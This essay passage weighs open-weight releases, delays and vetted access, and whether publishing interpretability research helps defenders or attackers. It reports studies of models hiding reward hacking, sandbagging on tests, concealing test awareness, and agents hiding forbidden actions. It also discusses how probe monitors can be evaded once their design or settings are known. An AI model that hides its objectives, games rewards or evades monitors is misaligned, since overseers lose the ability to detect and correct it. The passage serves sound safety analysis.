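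Some people favor open weights for reasons that have little to do with security. In October 2026, Elizabeth Seger, lead author of the 2023 report and now at the Tony Blair Institute, called preventing a concentration of power the clearest argument for open models. Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026) reports her view alongside a dispute between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who wants more open American models, and Anthropic's, Dario Amodei, who wants more caution. Both have money at stake, since Nvidia sells the chips needed to run open models and Anthropic sells access to closed ones. Seger's point holds whichever of them is right about security, because a few companies that decide who may use the best models also decide whose software gets repaired first.

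### What a delay buys

A developer can also delay publishing a model. OpenAI did this in 2019 with GPT-2, an early text generator. It withheld the largest version in February because it feared that people would use it to produce false news and spam. It published progressively larger versions during the year and released the largest in November, when it reported no strong evidence of misuse so far. Two other researchers had trained and published a model of about the same size in August, so from then on the delay no longer kept such a model from the public. GPT-2's text is crude by current standards, and its release turned out to matter little.

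Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for about two weeks while selected partners tested the model. Gabriel Wagner of the consultancy Concordia AI told Baptista and Chen that, as far as he knew, no Chinese lab had publicly given safety as a reason for such a delay before. It was a notable change of policy, but probably too short to make much difference. This is how many flaws the attackers in the example could expect to find when they first got the model, if defenders had it earlier:

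| Defenders' head start | Defenders' total testing | Flaws attackers find per month at first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 5.0 |
| Two weeks | 11,000 | 4.5 |
| Four months | 18,000 | 2.8 |
| Eight months | 26,000 | 1.9 |

A two-week delay cut the attackers' success rate by about a tenth, and an eight-month delay cut it by more than 60%. Even eight months would not bring the rate back to 0.5, where it was before either side had the model. The example also makes short delays look more effective than they would be, because it assumes that owners fix each flaw at once. In practice, owners often take months to release a fix, and users then take more time to install it. To make a difference, a delay would have to be long enough for defenders to fix flaws as well as find them.

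A delay would do more good if the developer used it to search important software for vulnerabilities with the model and pay for the fixes. The developer can find many of the vulnerabilities that an attacker would find first with the same model, though it can't find them all. It could then publish the weights once most users had the updates, instead of on a date chosen in advance. No developer appears to have released a model under such a condition.

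### Vetted access

With vetted access, the developer keeps the weights on its own servers and decides who may use the model's full abilities. Approved users send requests to those servers and never receive the weights, so they can't leak them. By contrast, when Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, somebody leaked them online within about a week.

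The best evidence for vetted access is the rise in disclosures that Mosk found among the Project Glasswing firms. The rise shows what defenders did with their access, but not how many attacks were prevented by restricting everyone else's. For this reason, Lbath and colleagues rate the evidence for access controls as weak. Developers check their customers' identities, but nobody has measured the effect on misuse.

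Vetted access also loses much of its value when an open model catches up. Partners had been using Mythos Preview for about four months when GLM-5.3 appeared. Attackers using GLM-5.3 can't exploit the flaws those partners fixed wherever users have installed the updates. But keeping Mythos Preview restricted after August could do little to stop attackers from building the kinds of exploits they can also build with GLM-5.3. Restriction works best when it gives defenders repeated, temporary head starts, so that they get each new closed model while open models catch up with the previous one.

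The developer could also vet and admit more people, such as maintainers of widely used libraries and researchers with long records of valid reports, who are easy enough to identify. This would give more defenders access but raise the chance of admitting an attacker, so the developer would have to keep monitoring what its users do. It wouldn't help people in countries that the developer refuses to serve.

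### Leaving knowledge out

A developer can also try to publish a model that never learned the dangerous material. To test this in *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed documents related to biological threats from the training text and trained language models from scratch on the rest. The models had 6.9 billion weights, which was small even for 2025. Filtering the text took less than 1% of the computing power used in training.

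The filtered models performed much worse on the removed subjects and as well as before on unrelated ones. Their performance on the removed subjects stayed low even after the team trained them on the missing material for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of text. By that measure, filtering was more than ten times as durable as existing safeguards added after training. This is the best result so far for a protection that stays with the weights after release. Filtering's main limit is that a model could still use dangerous information from the prompt or from a search.

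O'Brien and colleagues did not test security skills, which would probably be harder to leave out. To write good software, a model doesn't need to know how to make a biological virus more dangerous, but it does need to know that a program should check a length before copying memory. A model that knows this can also notice when the check is missing, as in Heartbleed. According to Mosk, Anthropic did not train Mythos Preview for security work, and the model's security abilities came from better reasoning about code and more independence. Removing everything that helps a model find flaws would also make it worse at fixing them.

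Developers still have some control over how useful their released models are to attackers. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find vulnerabilities, and another developer could leave that training out. It could also filter detailed accounts of how to turn flaws into working attacks out of the training data, while keeping ordinary advice on writing safe code. That might hold back attackers more than defenders, but attackers could still find such accounts on the web and give them to the model.

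## Does publishing interpretability findings help defenders or attackers?

Nobody can read a model's weights line by line. Interpretability researchers are trying to make them partly readable by working out what happens inside a model when it produces an output. A published method can help anyone with the weights inspect a model, much as source code helps people inspect a program. A published finding about a particular model is more like a vulnerability report, because it may reveal a weakness that the developer can't fix in copies people already have.

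### A decompiler for weights

As a model processes text, each layer of its network turns one long list of numbers into another. These numbers, called activations, change with the input, while the model's weights stay the same. A neuron is a unit that produces one activation. Researchers look for features, which are patterns of activations that a person can name, and circuits, which are groups of connected features or neurons that carry out a step of the model's computation.

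*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* traced such steps in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller commercial models. The paper's diagrams are hypotheses about part of the path from a prompt to an answer. The researchers tested these by altering the model's internal activity and seeing what changed.

Elhage and colleagues (2021), quoted in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), compared interpretability to turning a complicated binary back into readable source code. The comparison is useful, but nobody wrote source code for a model's weights, so there is no original to check an interpretation against.

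Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a newer kind of tool, which translates activations into plain English. It uses three copies of a model. The first processes ordinary text while researchers record its activations. The second turns an activation into a short description, and the third tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the second and third when the rebuilt activation is close to the original, on the theory that a good description must contain the information needed to rebuild it. Anthropic used the tool on a test of whether Claude would do something destructive while writing code, such as deleting important files. In 16% of cases, the descriptions suggested that Claude had recognized the test, although it never wrote that it had.

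The descriptions can be wrong, and sometimes mention details that aren't in the text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that the training does not directly reward descriptions for being readable or true. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* tested this with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, by starting training from entirely implausible descriptions. The finished tool rebuilt activations almost as accurately as usual, but 99.3% of its statements were implausible. People can catch many of an AI decompiler's plausible mistakes by running the recovered code beside the original program, but there is no equally simple way to confirm a statement about what a model was "thinking".

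### What a reading costs

Discourse put the cost of scanning all of its forum software for flaws at about $2,000. Nobody appears to have published a comparable figure for a leading AI model, or settled what a full reading of one would have to include.

Describing a model's features one by one can be cheap. The research group EleutherAI estimated some time ago that AI could describe 1.5 million features of GPT-2 for between $1,300 and $8,500, or less than a cent each, compared with about $200,000 in total using earlier methods. But GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, and separate descriptions don't explain how the features work together.

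Anthropic's plain-English tool takes more compute to run because it generates hundreds of tokens for every activation it describes. If each description takes 300 tokens, describing one layer's activations across a 100,000-token transcript takes 30 million tokens. Anthropic therefore considers it impractical to use the tool on every token of a long transcript or for large-scale monitoring of a model during training.

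Accuracy has improved quickly, at least for individual neurons. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) reports preliminary audits of the open-weight model Qwen3-32B by the interpretability company Goodfire. The audits counted a neuron's positive and negative outputs as separate "poles". About 90% of the poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% were not yet understood. In 2023, a project Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The new figures depend on what counts as one job, and Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis.

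*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper, tested how much such descriptions explain. AI agents studied neurons in another open-weight model and described them. A second AI that saw only a neuron's description could, with 95% accuracy, tell passages the neuron responded to from random text. This test is fairly easy, since a passage about Colorado, for example, is easy to tell from a random one. In a harder test, the researchers switched a neuron off and replaced its strong responses with ones predicted from its description. This repaired 73% of the damage that such a replacement could repair. So a description can identify a neuron's subject very well and still miss about a quarter of its measurable effect.

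Larger models also have more neurons to follow. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested how many neurons per token each of 23 open models needed to keep its predictions almost as good as with all of them. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed per token fell from 37.9% to 21.5% as the models grew, but the largest model still needed about twenty times as many as the smallest.

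Two leading research teams no longer have a full reading of a model as their main goal. Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025 that it had moved from ambitious reverse engineering to more immediate safety problems. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* on 3 December that Anthropic's team had also shifted its priorities, toward work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

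Lindsey's main reason is that developers may soon learn less from what models write. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than an earlier model's. Companies also need to find out why their agents have attacked real systems or tried to hide forbidden actions. Anthropic already runs monitors based partly on interpretability tools, though Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be the main defence. So the decision about what to publish is increasingly about monitors and less about complete maps of a model.

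### Searching for a hidden objective

In March 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic published an experiment testing how well outsiders can find a hidden problem in a model. One team trained a model to exploit known errors in the system that scored its answers and not to reveal this. Four other teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong, and three found the hidden objective. According to Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), their success relied heavily on samples of the training data, and the team without those samples failed.

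That is useful evidence about access, but it doesn't show how much reading the model's internals helped. The losing team had neither the training data nor the weights, so it could have failed because it lacked one or both, or by chance. If the training data was decisive, publishing weights and interpretability tools gives outside auditors only part of what they need.

Anthropic later used such a game to test its plain-English descriptions. The target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motive behind dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe and asking for tips. An AI auditor without the training data found the motive in less than 3% of attempts using other tools. With the descriptions, it succeeded more often, but still in only 12% to 15% of attempts.

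In a broader test, auditors often did better by questioning a model than by reading its internals. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, trained each of 56 models to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or being secretly loyal to a country, and not to admit it. An AI investigator then examined each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, succeeding if any was right.

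| Tools | Models tested | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | All | 35.5% |
| A second AI that writes many varied prompts (best version) | All | 58.0% |
| Ordinary conversation | Easiest group | 40.2% |
| Tools that read or alter internal activity (average) | Easiest group | 46.9% |

The models in the easiest group had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had weaker training against confessing. Internal tools helped little or not at all with models that had learned from example conversations. Sometimes a tool found the right evidence but the investigator failed to use it. The investigator was a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, so a better one might get more from the same tools. The test also came out three months before Anthropic published its plain-English descriptions.

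All these experiments use problems that researchers planted, and real ones may be harder to find. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), which examined whether auditors could spot models that deliberately did badly on tests, warns that ten models and one auditing team are too few to give reliable detection rates. The researchers also tried several of the most promising methods only after they knew which models were underperforming.

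### What outsiders gain

Researchers have released many of their tools. In 2024 Google DeepMind published Gemma Scope, a large set of tools already trained to pick out features in its open Gemma 2 models. Anthropic released its circuit-tracing tools for open-weight models in 2025, and in 2026 it released the code for its plain-English descriptions, with trained versions for several open models. Researchers often release smaller improvements too. *Circuits Updates* (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026) announced a better way to read the concepts a model represents partway through its work, and the code, trained tools and an online demonstration were published with it.

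Published interpretability findings help most with open-weight models, because outsiders need a model's weights to look inside it. Developers who adapt an open model can check what their training changed. A company that downloads an altered model from a stranger can look for hidden behaviours, as someone might search source code for a backdoor. Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that comparing an altered model's neurons with the original's helped an auditor find such behaviours. With a closed model, outsiders can only try a published method on other models and hope it works similarly on the closed one.

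Publication also lets other people find mistakes in the research. Goodfire's paper measured how few neurons a model needs per token on one model. Because it described its method and used open weights, inneratom-ai could extend the measurement to 23 models within three weeks. Some errors last much longer. In 2020 Cammarata and colleagues published an example from an image model in which the idea of a car seemed to be spread across neurons that respond to dogs. It became famous as evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts together. Cammarata now thinks they misread it, and knows of no other published example. As with flaws in open code, anyone could have checked, but that didn't mean someone soon would.

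Checking is also difficult because the field has no standard procedure for it. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, by Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, describes two papers that reached conflicting conclusions about the same behaviour. A third study found that both were partly right but their methods were too different to compare. There is also no equivalent of the CVE catalogue for problems in models, so nobody can count how often outsiders have used released tools to find a problem that a developer then fixed.

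### The case for holding back

In their 2023 post *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research*, Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan examined the risks of publishing but did not argue for general secrecy. They thought whether to publish a finding depended on how much it would help make AI safe compared with how much it would help make AI more capable.

A finding might reveal a better model design or give another researcher the idea for one. Two papers on improving models had already cited Anthropic's work on one kind of circuit as a main motivation. Better tools might also let developers test changes faster. Hobbhahn and Chan expected most findings to have little effect and a few to have a very large one, so several harmless publications would be weak evidence that the next would be harmless too. They advised caution by default because nobody can reliably withdraw a finding once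 it is online.

One commenter replied that so few people work on interpretability, and so many on capabilities, that publishing almost always helps safety catch up. Suppose both fields are ten years from their goals, and a finding makes interpretability research 10% faster and capabilities research 0.5% faster. Interpretability reaches its goal almost 11 months sooner, and capabilities only 18 days sooner. Safety still catches up somewhat even if 100 times as many people work on capabilities, so that the finding saves them more hours in total.

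This reply is weak because it assumes that the second number stays small. Lucius, one of several researchers whose opinions Hobbhahn and Chan collected, thought interpretability had not improved capabilities much because it was still very bad. On this view, anyone who understands a network well enough to make it safe can also build a better one. Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, also expected that real success in interpretability would help both safety and capabilities, but he thought the safety benefits were worth it and opposed secrecy.

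The historical evidence on whether interpretability research improves models depends on what counts as interpretability. A reply quoted in *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* says that none of the capability advances credited to such work is known to have lasted as models grew. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* argues that studying attention, the mechanism that connects different parts of a text in a model, has led to many fundamental improvements. Much of that research was informal analysis of how models behave, and a publishing rule that only safety researchers followed would have done little to stop it. No study seems to have measured how much published interpretability findings have sped up model improvement.

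Secrecy would also slow the improvement of interpretability tools. The writer 1a3orn, quoted in the comments, compares them to early cars, which got better because thousands of people used and modified them. 1a3orn would accept capabilities arriving six months sooner if developers everywhere could look inside their models fairly easily. Nate Soares, another respondent, would prefer a large community that shared findings freely among its members and promised not to use them to build more capable AI, but he admitted that this would take "magic coordination powers". When a commenter asked how it could work beyond a single organization, nobody had a worked-out plan.

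Findings can also reveal weak safeguards. Shone and Dunlap studied public models that had been through "unlearning", which is meant to remove hazardous knowledge, in this case about cyberattacks. Most of the methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge instead. Publishing this warns developers not to rely on those methods and strengthens the case for leaving dangerous material out of the training data, but it also alerts attackers that the knowledge may still be there. Developers can act on the warning only in their next model, and Shevlane and Dafoe doubted that disclosure helps defenders in such cases. The added danger is probably modest for now, because people can already remove open models' safeguards without such research, and knowing about a closed model's internals is little use without its weights.

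Hobbhahn and Chan raised a different problem, which they compared to leaking a test. Developers who know how a monitor detects deception may train a model until the monitor no longer flags it. The training might remove the deception, or only the signs that the monitor detects. Keeping a monitor secret from the public does not prevent this, because developers know how their own monitors work. They have to reserve some tests and never train against them. Secrecy could do more to keep descriptions of monitors out of the text used to train future models. Developers can filter that text, but Hobbhahn and Chan did not expect any filter to catch everything.

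### Would a monitor still work if its design were known?

Kerckhoffs's principle says that a cipher should stay safe even when the enemy knows everything except the key, which suggests a similar test for monitors. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (September 2026) described a monitor that detects when a model cheats to get a high score instead of doing its task. The monitor uses probes, small classifiers that read a model's activations. The published method corresponds to the cipher's design, and the closest thing to a key is the particular probe, meaning the exact weights it gives the activations and the score at which it raises an alarm.

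Henry's *Unread, Not Unreadable* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers cut a probe's detection rate to zero, but only with access to the probe or control over the model's training. This suggests that a probe's settings are worth protecting, but they are harder to keep secret than a cipher's key. Nobody can work out the key from the cipher's design because it is random, whereas a probe's settings come from the model, so someone who applies the same method to the same weights will probably get a similar probe. Withholding the settings for an open-weight model is therefore a little like scrambling fetchmail's passwords, which Raymond thought pointless.

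Keeping the probe's settings secret works better when the model's weights are private too. But if the settings leak, the developer can't replace them as easily as a leaked cryptographic key. A new probe for the same model may rely on much the same internal signal, so whatever defeated the old probe may also defeat the new one.

Unlike a cipher, which protects messages from an outsider, a probe reads activity that the monitored model itself produces. A model might learn about the monitor from its training data, but it is unclear whether this would let it change its internal activity enough to escape notice. Researchers could test this directly by running the same tasks with and without an accurate description of the monitor in the prompt, then comparing how much misbehaviour the monitor catches. Nobody appears to have published such a test of the monitors that leading developers now use. AISI's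 *Technical primer* (December 2026) described the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques as poorly understood.

### Partial publication

Developers don't have to choose between publishing everything and publishing nothing:

| What the developer does | Who can check the work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Publishes the method but not the settings | Anyone with a suitable model | People with the monitored model's weights may be able to recreate the settings |
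| Shares both with chosen auditors | A few approved people | Everyone else has to trust the auditors |
| Publishes both after a delay | Anyone, but later | There may still be no fix when the delay ends |

For a monitor on a closed model, publishing the method but withholding the settings is usually the best of these options. Other researchers can test the method on open models and find its general faults, without attackers getting the exact monitor they would face. But a method that works on open models may fail on a closed one, and outsiders can't tell how well the developer has applied it.

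Auditors can check that. In *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) propose that independent evaluators work inside AI companies. The evaluators would test whether monitors cover all of a company's internal uses of AI, and whether they would catch an agent secretly acting on its own. Apollo Research, the evaluation company that Hobbhahn now leads, has announced a first pilot with OpenAI. The public would still have to take the auditors' word for the results, as it does with the cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI are withholding. Without a standard way to check interpretability experiments, two competent auditors might also disagree for reasons that outsiders couldn't judge.

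Delaying publication is most useful when the developer can fix something before the delay ends. If researchers find a weakness in a closed model's safeguards, the developer can replace the safeguards on its own servers and then publish. With an open-weight model, a delay only gives users time to move to a newer version, and many may not. If the concern is that a finding will make AI more capable, the developer has nothing to fix. The delay then mainly preserves the developer's lead, which gives the company a commercial reason to call its most valuable findings dangerous.

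Hobbhahn and Chan suggested showing the riskiest work to a few trusted people first and publishing low-risk work widely. They considered detection methods, such as probes, less likely to speed up capabilities progress than basic discoveries about networks. Monitors are therefore among the safer things to publish with respect to capabilities, but they also lose the most value if publication teaches a person or model how to evade them.
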